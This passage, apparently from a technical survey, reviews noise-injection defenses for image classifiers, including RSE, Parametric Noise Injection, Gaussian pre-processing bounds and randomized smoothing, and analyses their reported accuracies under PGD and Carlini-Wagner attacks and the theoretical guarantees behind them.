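Liu and colleagues tested RSE on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. The attack minimizes ‖x′ − x‖² + c·g(x′), where g is low when the network misclassifies x′, so a larger c makes the attacker accept more distortion. Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to RSE's randomness.

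| Value of c | Accuracy with RSE | Accuracy with input noise in training only and bounded activations | Accuracy with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.0% | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.03 | 86.1% | 47.9% | 8.9% |
| 0.06 | 79.4% | 30.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 20.7% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 34.8% | 13.5% | 2.2% |

Comparing RSE with the defense that adds noise only in training doesn't isolate the effect of prediction noise, because that defense used input noise four times weaker and a different activation function. A separate ablation comes closer to isolating it. With noise only at prediction, accuracy was about 20% even without an attack. With noise only in training, the network failed under weaker attacks than full RSE did. The RSE paper concludes that averaging at prediction is crucial, but switching the noise off also gives the attacker exact gradients, so full RSE could have done better because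 its noise obstructed the attack.

Comparing one pass with fifty gives some idea of what averaging contributes. Fifty passes were about 8 points more accurate than one for c below 0.4 and less accurate for c above 1, as expected of a vote once most of the draws are wrong. A single noisy pass therefore already has most of RSE's lead over the undefended network. An experimenter could measure how much of that lead comes from obstructing the attacker by fixing the fifty noise draws, revealing them, and letting the attacker differentiate through all fifty passes. Robustness that comes from the weights or from averaging would remain.

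### The penalty that layer noise adds

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived a penalty that does measure slope. Suppose the trainer adds noise of standard deviation σₖ to the values at every layer k except the last, with k = 0 for the input. Let Jₖ be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the values at layer k. For the squared loss, the noise adds approximately

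R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² E[‖Jₖ‖²]

where ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The k = 0 term is the Tikhonov penalty for input noise, and the other terms penalize steepness as measured from each inner layer. For cross-entropy, tr(JₖᵀHJₖ) replaces ‖Jₖ‖². Here H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the raw class scores.

The penalty is heaviest on layers near the output. In a network with one unit per layer and no nonlinearity, f(x) = w₂w₁x, the penalty is ½(σ₀²w₁²w₂² + σ₁²w₂²), so w₁ appears in one term and w₂ in both. In a deeper network, the slope of layer k appears in k terms, and Camuto and colleagues found that noise does make later layers smoother than earlier ones.

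They also trained networks with the penalty R in place of the noise. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, these networks had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. A deterministic penalty can therefore reproduce most of the effect of layer noise on training. They report larger margins and confidence that better matches accuracy, but these results leave open how much the penalty helps under attack.

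### Noisy layers as a differential equation

A penalty on the weights can't explain a benefit from drawing noise at prediction. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, look for one in the theory of stochastic differential equations. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + f(hₙ). With many blocks and small corrections, the hidden state h approximately follows a differential equation in which depth plays the role of time. Noise adds a second term:

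dh = f(h, t) dt + G(h, t) dB

B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a sum of independent Gaussian steps. If G doesn't depend on h, the noise is additive, as in RSE. If G is proportional to f, the equation approximates dropout, which switches off units at random.

The paper's toy example is dx = x dt + σx dB. Without noise, a small difference between two starting points grows as eᵗ. With noise, the solution is x₀ exp((1 − σ²/2)t + σB), so almost every path shrinks to zero once σ² exceeds 2. (The paper prints σ² instead of σ²/2 and gets a threshold of σ = 1.) This shrinks an attacker's perturbation, but it also erases the differences between classes, because every starting point ends up at zero. The average of x still grows as eᵗ for any σ, because a few paths grow very large. At σ = 2.8 and t = 1, the median path has fallen to 5% of its starting value, while the mean has grown by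 a factor of 2.7.

The general argument tracks the difference between the clean and the perturbed image as both pass through the same noise path. Additive noise such as RSE's is identical for both images and cancels in the subtraction, so the argument applies only to noise whose size depends on the hidden state and doesn't explain why RSE's noise should help. It also implies that the benefit would remain if the defender froze the noise, while the theorem for noise at any layer, which comes with Gaussian pre-processing, compares label distributions under independent draws. On clean CIFAR-10 images, noise raised the continuous network's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.6%, which is evidence of regularization rather than robustness.

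### Learning how much noise to add

RSE requires choosing the noise levels by hand. *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI; He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) makes them trainable. In the default version of PNI, each weight v in a layer becomes v + αη, where η is Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Each layer has a single α, which starts at 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is the sum, over the layer's weights, of each weight's usual gradient times its η, so gradient descent can adjust α along with the other parameters.

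PNI is part of adversarial training, which minimizes the average of the losses on clean and adversarial images. Seven PGD steps through the noisy network produce each adversarial image, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At prediction, the network processes each image once, with fresh noise.

Without adversarial training, α fell to between 0.001 and 0.009 in every layer, and accuracy was 92.1% on clean images and 0% under PGD. He and colleagues say that gradient descent removes the noise to fit the training data more closely. The formula for R suggests the same, since the penalty is never negative and grows with the square of the noise, so less noise always means a smaller penalty. On adversarial images, however, a random change can undo the attack and lower the loss. With adversarial training, α stayed between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers of a 20-layer network and was at most 0.033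 in the other fifteen. When the adversarial training examples were made without the noise, one layer's α grew to 5.9 and accuracy under PGD was only 18.1%.

On CIFAR-10, full PNI raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 84.9% compared with adversarial training alone, and accuracy under PGD from 39.1% to 45.9%. He and colleagues attribute this to regularization, on the grounds that a regularizer should improve accuracy under attack without lowering it on clean images. They also measured the same trained networks with the noise switched off at prediction:

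| Accuracy under PGD | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| 32 layers | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| 44 layers | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| 56 layers | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| 20 layers, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

These results contradict the regularization account. A regularizer's benefit should remain when the noise is turned off, but four of the five noise-free networks did worse than a network trained with adversarial training alone. Adding the noise to the input or the activations instead gave the same pattern. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the networks did not simply need the noise to function. Perhaps the noise weakened the attack during training, so the networks learned to resist only a weaker one.

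He et al. deny that PNI merely obstructs the attacker. They point out that PGD beats a one-step attack, that it reduces accuracy to zero when the budget is large enough, and that PNI keeps its advantage when PGD takes 100 steps. But their PGD uses a single noise draw per step, and taking more such steps may not find the worst x′. EOT would be a better test. PNI also shows less of an advantage in their C&W results. The average ℓ2 distortion needed to fool the wide 20-layer network was 1.95 with PNI and 1.97 without it, although PNI raised the figure for ResNet-18, a larger network, from 2.39 to 2.62.

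### Where the noise goes and whether training must include it

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared both defenses under attacks adapted to the noise. Under C&W, PNI was about as robust as adversarial training alone at most levels of distortion. RSE was more robust than adversarial training under C&W but less robust under PGD, the attack used in the adversarial training. Averaging over 10 noise draws per PGD step lowered RSE's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws added little, so part of RSE's apparent robustness came from the noise obstructing the attack. RSE combined with adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone and, in most cases, better than PNI.

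The location of the noise also affected RSE's robustness. On CIFAR-10 under the C&W attack, RSE with noise before every convolution layer was more robust than versions with noise only at the inner layers or only at the input, even when the input noise was raised to 0.3. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise worked equally well.

Whether a network must be trained with noise depends on how strong the noise is. When Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to the weights of a finished network, a standard deviation of 0.01 affected neither accuracy nor robustness, while 0.02 reduced the network to guessing. A network trained with the noise tolerated 0.07 and became more robust, though it lost some clean accuracy. Activations tolerate more noise than weights because they vary about ten times as much, which may be why RSE did better than weight noise. Training with noise therefore helps at least indirectly,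 by letting the network tolerate enough noise during prediction to improve robustness.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* compares the effect of adding noise to different single layers, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The researchers froze the network up to the noisy layer and retrained the rest with noise of fixed total strength. Under a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, at an attack strength of 0.10, independent noise gave 50% accuracy in the first convolution layer and 26% in the second. Noise with the same correlations that attacks produce in each layer gave 49% in the first and 54% in the second. Noise worked less well in the fully connected layers near the output, which is consistent with PNI, where training favored the early layers.

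### Stochastic architectures since 2025

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, design a network, HyCAS, to control the Lipschitz constant. It combines convolutions whose constant is at most 1 with random filters and random masks, which are redrawn during both training and prediction. The masks raise the bound for each block from 1 to 2, so the noise weakens the guarantee. The bounds for successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks are guaranteed only a constant of at most 1,024, although the paper claims a bound of 2 for the whole stack. A certificate that relies on a bound of 2 for the whole network needs a further argument.

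On chest X-rays, a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered HyCAS's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.6%, while accuracy with adversarial training fell from 89.1% to 74.7%. HyCAS's small loss could mean that it is very robust or that its noise weakened the attack. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that attackers have often defeated earlier noisy networks by averaging over the noise.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports how much averaging matters for another stochastic defense. Raising the number of draws per PGD step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 of those points came from going from 10 to 20 draws, so the accuracy measured with 20 draws probably still overestimated the defense's robustness.

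*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines the hidden features of several forward passes at prediction. The paper tests this defense with an attack through all the passes at once, which took eight times as long with 100-step PGD. The defended model was still more robust than competing defenses were against attacks made without knowledge of them, which suggests that averaging features at prediction does more than obstruct attacks.

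Noise can also lower an attacker's success rate without changing any predicted labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defense that multiplies the raw class scores by a random factor. If the factor is positive and the same for every class, the predicted label never changes, so the adversarial risk is the same as the undefended network's. The defense still cut the success rate by at least about 45% for an attack that searches by querying the scores, even when the attacker averaged repeated queries. A wider range of factors protected better because the attacker needed more queries to estimate the true scores.

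## Gaussian pre-processing: mapping images to distributions over labels

A noisy network's accuracy under attack depends partly on how good the attack is, so experiments alone can't show what the noise contributes. In 2019 Pinot and colleagues derived a limit on the damage any attacker within the budget can do, by calculating how much the network's label distribution can change when the image changes a little. Two years later they extended the theory from neural networks to all randomized classifiers. They also gave a simpler bound for adding Gaussian noise to the image, which they call Gaussian pre-processing.

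### Why a deterministic classifier has to jump

Suppose a deterministic classifier labels one image "cat" and another "truck". Every point on the straight line between the two images is a blend of them. The label has to change somewhere along this line, and the images on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together.

This is an instance of the topological fact that a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set is constant. If the classifier were continuous, the images with any given label would form a set that is both open and closed. In a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both, so every image would have the same label. Digital images have whole-number pixel values and don't strictly form a connected space, but you can still turn the cat into the truck by changing one pixel value by one brightness step at a time. At least one of those steps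 changes the label.

Label distributions form a connected set, because one can move from "certainly cat" to "certainly truck" through the mixtures in between. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x as input and outputs "truck" if x is positive. If we first add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x, the probability of "truck" is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. This probability rises continuously with x and is 16% at x = −σ, 50% at zero and 84% at x = σ.

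The topological argument proves that a deterministic classifier has jumps, but not that they are near any real photograph. If every cat picture were more than twice the perturbation budget away from every truck picture, a classifier could put all its jumps in the empty space between them and have an adversarial risk of zero. Trained networks do have jumps close to real photographs, and topology doesn't explain why. The argument does explain why randomized classifiers can meet a definition of robustness that no useful deterministic classifier can.

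### Robustness as closeness between distributions

In the 2021 definition, a randomized classifier m is (α, ε)-robust with respect to a distance D between distributions if

D(m(x), m(x + τ)) ≤ ε for every image x and every perturbation τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ α

This definition of robustness does not involve the true label, so a classifier that ignores the image and always draws from the same distribution is perfectly robust, with ε = 0. The definition is therefore useful only together with a measurement of accuracy.

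With the total variation distance and ε below 1, the definition rules out every deterministic classifier except the constant ones. Two distributions that put all their mass on different labels have a total variation distance of 1, so a deterministic classifier must give the same label to any two images within α of each other. Steps of length at most α connect any two images, so all images get the same label.

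The 2019 definition was more lenient because it allowed exceptions for a share γ of the images. A deterministic classifier satisfies it if perturbations of size up to α can change its label for no more than that share of images, which is what people usually mean by a robust classifier.

The meaning of ε depends on the choice of distance. For label distributions p and q, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences |pₖ − qₖ| over the labels k. The alternative is the Rényi divergence of order β, for β greater than 1:

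D_β(p, q) = (1/(β − 1)) log Σ qₖ (pₖ/qₖ)^β

This divergence compares probabilities by their ratios. As β falls to 1, it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which underlies the cross-entropy loss, and as β goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio pₖ/qₖ. If a label's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the change adds less than 0.01 to the total variation distance, but the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. The divergence is infinite if p gives positive probability to a label that has zero probability under q.

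Pinot and colleagues judged the candidates by how well they suit classification, whether a bound on one implies a bound on others, and how easy they are to compute. They considered total variation the natural choice for classification but hard to compute, and built the 2019 theory on the Rényi divergence, which has a simple formula for common kinds of noise. A small Rényi divergence also guarantees a small total variation distance:

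TV ≤ (3/2) · (√(1 + 4D_β/9) − 1)^½

This approach has a precedent in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing any one person's data. There, a small change means replacing one person's record, which must leave the distribution of the published result nearly the same. *On the impact of randomization on robustness in machine learning* (Pinot, 2020) takes its noise mechanism for classifiers from this literature.

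### Noise at any layer

The 2019 theorem covers noise at any one layer of a network. Let Δ be the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, defined as the largest distance by which a perturbation of length α can move the values that reach the noise layer. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each of those values, the network's label distributions satisfy

D_β(m(x), m(x + τ)) ≤ βΔ²/(2σ²)

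The layers after the noise do not appear in the formula because they can make two distributions more alike but never less. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. It holds for total variation because any event about the label, such as "the answer is truck", is also an event about the noisy values, namely that they fall in the region that the later layers label "truck". The total variation distance between two distributions of noisy values is the largest difference in probability over all events, so the difference for this one event can't exceed it. The same inequality holds for the Rényi divergence.

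The theorem also covers many other kinds of noise from the exponential family, the distributions whose density has the form exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z)). Here t and k are fixed functions, θ is a parameter, and u(θ) makes the total probability 1. The bound is then

ε = ‖θ‖ ω_t(Δ) + ω_k(Δ)

where ω_t(Δ) is the most that t can change when its argument moves by Δ, and ω_k(Δ) is the same for k. Gaussian noise needs its own proof because its t includes the square of z, and the square can change by any amount when z is large.

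Laplace noise, with a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) for each value, shows how loose the general bound can be. For noise on the image, the bound is the sum of the absolute pixel changes divided by b. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image reaches a sum of 27.7. With a standard deviation of 0.5, b is 0.354 and the bound is about 78, which guarantees practically nothing. Most of the looseness arises because the proof replaces every order β with the highest one. At order 1, a direct calculation shows that the divergence is at most 1.0 for any attack within this budget, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

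Networks tolerate more noise at a deeper layer than on the image, but the extra noise does not necessarily give more protection, because the guarantee depends on Δ/σ. On CIFAR-10, a network with σ = 2.0 at the first hidden layer kept 88.6% accuracy on clean images, while one with σ = 0.5 on the image kept 82.4%. But if the first layer stretches distances by a factor of four, noise of 2.0 after it protects no better than noise of 0.5 before it, and training can produce such weights. Consistent with this, a network with σ = 1.55 at the first hidden layer performed about the same as one with σ = 0.2 on the image, with 90.0% versus 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 52.6% versus 53.9% under PGD. With noise on the image, Δ equals α and does not have to be estimated.

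### The bound for Gaussian noise on the image

For noise on the image there is also an exact formula for the total variation distance, which Pinot and colleagues derived in 2021. The noisy copies of x and of x + τ follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centers. The event that best distinguishes them is that the noisy image lies closer to x than to x + τ. These noisy images fill one side of a plane halfway between the two centers, at a distance of α/2 from each if τ has length α. Only the component of the noise along τ can carry a copy across the plane, so a noisy copy of x stays on its own side with probability Φ(α/2σ), and a noisy copy of x + τ lands there with probability 1 − Φ(α/2σ). The difference is

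TV = 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1

By data processing, the label distributions differ by no more than this, whatever the classifier. Giving a wrong answer is one of the events that the distance covers, so its probability at x + τ exceeds its probability at x by at most the same amount. This holds for every image and every permitted τ, including the worst one, and therefore also for the average:

AdvRisk(m) ≤ Risk(m) + 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1

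With an ℓ2 budget of α = 0.5, the error rate can rise by at most 0.68 for σ = 0.25, 0.38 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. When α is small compared with σ, the bound is about 0.4 α/σ, and it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. An attack that uses expectation over transformation cannot exceed the bound, but an attacker who knows the actual noise draw can, because the classifier's output can again change abruptly once the noise is fixed.

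Computing the total variation distance directly, as was done in 2021, gives a tighter result than bounding it using the Rényi divergence. For α = σ, the divergence of order 1 is 0.5, and the inequality relating the two measures bounds the distance by 0.49, while its exact value is 0.38.

A linear classifier shows that the exact bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Take an image at distance α/2 from the boundary, on the correct side, and let α = σ. The noisy classifier is wrong 31% of the time without an attack and 69% of the time when the attacker pushes the image straight across the boundary. This 38-point increase equals the bound.

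### Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10

The bound on how much further accuracy can fall holds for any classifier, but it is of little use if the noise alone already makes the classifier inaccurate. Pinot and colleagues therefore train with the same noise that they use at prediction.

Adding more noise lowers accuracy on clean images, even when the network is trained with noise. The table combines the total variation bound with the clean accuracies that Pinot and colleagues measured in 2019 for a 28-layer network. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so every σ and budget here is twice what it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

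| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Guaranteed, budget 0.25 | Guaranteed, budget 0.5 | Guaranteed, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 26.7% | none | none | none |
| 0.13 | 93.1% | 63.2% | 26.7% | none | none |
| 0.20 | 91.3% | 71.6% | 44.5% | 12.4% | none |
| 0.32 | 87.6% | 75.2% | 57.2% | 31.1% | none |
| 0.50 | 82.4% | 74.4% | 62.7% | 44.1% | 14.1% |

In their 2021 abstract, Pinot and colleagues claim a clean accuracy of over 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at a budget of 0.5. Both numbers fit the network with σ = 0.5, although its guarantee is 82.4% minus 38.3 points, or 44.1%, slightly less than 45%. Their budget of 0.5 is only 0.25 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, below the typical ℓ2 budgets of 0.4 to 0.8. At a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee is 14.1% (last column), not far above the 10% from random guessing. Pinot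 and colleagues call the guarantees insufficient beyond a budget of 0.5 on their scale for CIFAR-10, and beyond 0.3 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories.

Making the label distribution change slowly doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. With σ = 0.5, the label distributions of two images can differ by 0.9 in total variation once the images are 1.65 apart. At that distance, the root-mean-square difference between their pixel values is less than four brightness steps, and photographs of different objects nearly always differ by much more. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an accurate classifier that tolerates this noise. Accuracy more likely falls because networks have trouble learning to recognize noisy images from 50,000 examples.

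### Bounds from the Rényi divergence

The 2019 paper has a different bound on the damage, in terms of the Shannon entropy H of the output distribution, which is zero when the classifier always gives the same answer and log K when it guesses evenly among K labels:

AdvRisk(m) − Risk(m) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) E[ e^(−H(m(x))) ]

Here ε is the bound on the Rényi divergence. Pinot and colleagues use this formula to describe a trade-off. With very strong noise, ε goes to zero and the classifier guesses at random, so with ten classes its risk and adversarial risk are both 0.9. Without noise, the entropy is zero, but ε is infinite wherever an attack changes the label.

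The formula is loose when the attacker is weak. Suppose the classifier gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 at every image. Then e^(−H) is 0.72, and the formula allows a loss of 28 percentage points even if the attacker's budget is zero. The proof draws one label for the clean image and one for the attacked image independently, and counts every disagreement as damage, even though two independent draws from the same distribution often disagree. The total variation proof avoids this problem by comparing the two error probabilities directly.

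A misprint makes the entropy bound look better than it is. The 2021 theorem gives the Gaussian divergence as βα²/(2σ), but its proof gives the correct βα²/(2σ²). The 2022 journal version by Pinot and colleagues has the same misprint in the theorem and in the formula for the guaranteed accuracy. For σ = α = 0.5, the correct entropy bound on the accuracy loss is at least 39 points whatever the entropy, so it is weaker than the total variation bound of 38 points. With the misprint, the entropy bound could be as low as 22 points. The reported 0.45 might come from using the misprinted formula for the published guarantee curves, or from rounding.

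A third bound is multiplicative:

AdvRisk(m) ≤ (e^ε Risk(m))^((β−1)/β)

Pinot and colleagues find it hard to analyze, but for Gaussian noise one can work out the best order β. With L = −log Risk(m), the result is

AdvRisk(m) ≤ exp( −(√L − α/(σ√2))² )

as long as √L is larger than α/(σ√2). This bound is much better than the additive one for an accurate classifier. If the error rate under noise is 1% and α is half of σ, an attacker can raise it to 4% at most, whereas the total variation bound permits 21%. For the CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 17.6% and α = σ, the order reverses, with 69% from the multiplicative bound and 56% from the additive one. The best possible bound for Gaussian noise uses the error probability at each image separately, and the certificates of randomized smoothing are based on it.

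### Measured accuracy beyond the guarantee

Pinot and colleagues also attacked their networks, averaging each gradient over 80 noise draws.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.32 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |

PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, or 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 0.06 has an ℓ2 length of 3.3. At that length, with σ = 0.5, the theorem allows a loss of up to 99.9 points. The 58.7% under PGD is therefore an experimental result without theoretical support.

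The experiment probably overstates the robustness. The same attack left an undefended network 38.4% accurate, although PGD usually brings the accuracy of such networks close to zero at this budget. Accuracy was also still falling when the attack stopped. For σ = 0.32, it was 72.0% after 10 steps, 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20. Ten steps of size 0.006 barely reach the edge of the budget. Pinot and colleagues add that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken their results, though never below the guaranteed accuracy.

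The advantage over adversarial training also depended on the data and the attack. On ImageNet, a network with noise of σ = 0.1 was 30.1% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 10.0% for an adversarially trained network. Under PGD, the noisy network was less accurate, at 6.1% compared with 23.9%. It was also less accurate on clean images, at 62.5% compared with 73.9%.

### Error on new images

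The bounds so far compare the error rate with and without an attacker on the same distribution of images. A trainer sees only a sample of n images and also needs to know the generalization gap, which is how much higher the error rate will be on new images. Pinot and colleagues argue that robust randomized classifiers have a small generalization gap if the training images lie close enough together.

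The argument covers the n training images with N balls of radius α, where N is the smallest number that suffices. For a given true label, the error probability of an (α, ε)-robust classifier anywhere in a ball is within ε of its value at the center. So N × K numbers, one for each combination of ball and label, determine the classifier's performance on the whole training set to within ε.

How much a trainer can overfit with that many numbers is a question for the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of some classifier in a family can match n random plus and minus signs. In a group of s images that share one loss value, the signs mostly cancel and their sum is typically about √s. Adding up √s over all N × K groups gives at most √(NKn), and dividing by n gives the bound

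Rademacher complexity ≤ √(NK/n) + ε

The generalization gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term that allows for an unlucky sample. This term is about 0.02 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

The bound is uninformative for photographs. Two images can share a ball of radius 0.5 only if they are at most 1.0 apart, which means that their pixel values differ by about 2.3 brightness steps on average. Only near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 are that close, so practically every image needs its own ball. With N = n and K = 10, the first term is √10, about 3.2, although the gap can never exceed 1. To bring twice the first term below 0.1, twelve balls would have to cover all 50,000 images.

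The second term is also too large. Pinot and colleagues state the result with a single ε in their introduction, but doubling the Rademacher complexity also doubles ε, and going from risk to adversarial risk adds a third ε. With α = σ, ε is about 0.38 and three times that is about 1.15, so the combined bound would exceed 1 and be vacuous even if a single ball covered everything. One can use smaller balls for the generalization step, since Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for every α at once, but then even fewer images share a ball.

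Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative in high dimensions, because the number of balls needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. They suggest that real images may lie near a low-dimensional surface, in which case a few balls could be enough. Their experiments don't measure the generalization gap. The CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.15 met the definition of a robust randomized classifier and still had a gap of 22 points.

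The result resembles a 2012 bound by Xu and Mannor. As Pinot and colleagues describe it, Xu and Mannor divide the input space into fixed cells and consider learning algorithms whose loss varies little within each cell. The number of cells takes the place of N. Placing balls around the training images works better if the images occupy a small part of the space, because empty regions don't add to N. If the images are scattered, both methods need too many regions. The 2012 analysis also applies to deterministic classifiers, so the link between slowly varying losses and generalization is not specific to randomized ones.

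PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting regions. They concern a distribution Q over classifiers, chosen after training, and compare it with a distribution P fixed beforehand. The loss under attack lies between 0 and 1 like the ordinary loss, so a standard form of the theorem covers it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

average AdvRisk under Q ≤ average training AdvRisk under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

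where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A mixture's adversarial risk is never higher than the average over its members, so the bound also holds for the randomized classifier that draws from Q for each answer. With 50,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 5,000, the last term is 0.22, and it reaches 1 when the divergence is about 100,000. The number of pixels doesn't enter.

This theorem gives no useful bound for Gaussian pre-processing, which adds noise to the image but keeps the weights fixed, because the divergence of a single set of weights from any continuous distribution P is infinite. The weights themselves must be random, as in Parametric Noise Injection. The bound also requires the adversarial risk on the training images, which an attack can only estimate from below. The total variation argument is stronger here because it replaces the unknown worst case with the measurable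 ordinary error rate plus a known number.

### Softmax scores are continuous too

A deterministic neural network ends with a softmax function, which turns its raw class scores into probabilities that depend continuously on the image. An ordinary network may therefore seem to map images to label distributions gradually without needing noise.

The network loses this continuity when it returns the most probable label, because that label changes abruptly at the decision boundary. Drawing the label from the softmax probabilities instead would avoid the jump and give a randomized classifier to which the definition applies. But continuity doesn't limit how quickly the probabilities can change. In ordinary networks, the softmax probability of the right label often falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over a distance far smaller than the attacker's budget.

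Drawing a label from the softmax is a form of noise injection. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the raw scores and returning the label with the highest total selects each label with exactly its softmax probability. In terms of the 2019 theorem, this is noise at the last layer, so the relevant sensitivity is the entire network's. If a perturbation can change each raw score by up to Δ, the ratio of a label's probabilities before and after can be as large as e^(2Δ). A guarantee therefore requires a limit on how fast the scores can change with the input, which is the network's Lipschitz constant. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, notes that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, and that earlier upper bounds were either loose or required heavy computation.

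Adding noise to the image avoids the difficulty because the noise acts before the network stretches any distances. The label probabilities then change by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, however steep the network is. The noise contributes this known bound, and a deterministic network whose Lipschitz constant is known to be small could offer a similar guarantee through its softmax. Dividing the raw scores by a large constant would also slow the change, but it pushes all the probabilities toward 1/K, so a label drawn from them is wrong more often.

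A slower change doesn't in itself lower the adversarial risk, as adding noise to a linear classifier shows. Consider one image at distance α − s from the boundary and another at α + s, both on the correct side. Without noise, the attacker always succeeds on the nearer image and never on the farther one. With noise, the classifier mislabels the attacked images with probabilities Φ(s/σ) and 1 − Φ(s/σ), which again add up to one. For s = σ, the error rates change from 100% and 0% to 84% and 16%, and the average stays at 50%. The noise lowers the average only if more images lie at the nearer distance than at the farther one, meaning that the attacker already succeeded on most of them without noise. The noise also causes errors when nobody attacks, which makes the difference between risk and adversarial risk look smaller.

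For a linear classifier, any broader gain has to come from moving the boundary, which training with noise can do. Voting over many noise draws doesn't help, because with a single linear boundary the vote returns the original classifier.

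## Randomized smoothing: certificates from averaging over noise

A majority vote over noisy copies of an input leaves a linear classifier unchanged, but it can remove errors from a classifier with an irregular boundary. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, picture adversarial examples as tiny islands of wrong answers. Random noise rarely lands on an island, but an attacker can nudge an image onto one. A majority vote over the whole neighborhood removes these errors because the islands fill so little of it.

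Randomized smoothing turns this idea into a guarantee. It starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to labels, and defines the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c )

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. For each image, the defender then computes a certified radius, an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation can change the answer of g.

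### Small islands lose the vote

Suppose f is right everywhere around an image except in a thin slab of width 0.05 that starts at a distance of 0.1. An attacker can fool f by moving the image slightly more than 0.1. But with σ = 0.25, at most 8% of the noisy copies fall in the slab, even when the image is at its center, so the vote is right however far the attacker moves the image. The vote can be wrong only if the slab is wider than 1.35σ, which is about 0.34 here.

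Regions of misclassified inputs that are small in every direction contain far fewer of the noisy copies. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of misclassified inputs would need a radius of about 13.9 to contain half of the copies.

Voting treats an island of error the same way as a category that really occupies a thin region. Lange and colleagues warn that smoothing strong enough to remove the islands also adds a lot of error once the correct classifier is more complicated than a single flat boundary. Their example is a band between two parallel planes that are much closer together than the attacker's budget. Relabeling every point whose label differs from the majority in its noisy neighborhood would erase the band.

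### Certificates from differential privacy and the Rényi divergence

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first certificate of this kind. They treat the image as a database and its pixels as the records. A randomized function A is differentially private if, for any two neighboring inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

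P( A(x) ∈ S ) ≤ e^η P( A(x′) ∈ S ) + γ

with small numbers η and γ. In their application, neighbors are images within the attacker's budget, and A is a network with a noise layer that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class. They prove that the same inequality holds for the average scores. If the leading class has average score p_A and the runner-up p_B, an attack can lower the first to (p_A − γ)/e^η at worst and raise the second to e^η p_B + γ. The leader stays ahead if

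p_A > e^(2η) p_B + (1 + e^η) γ

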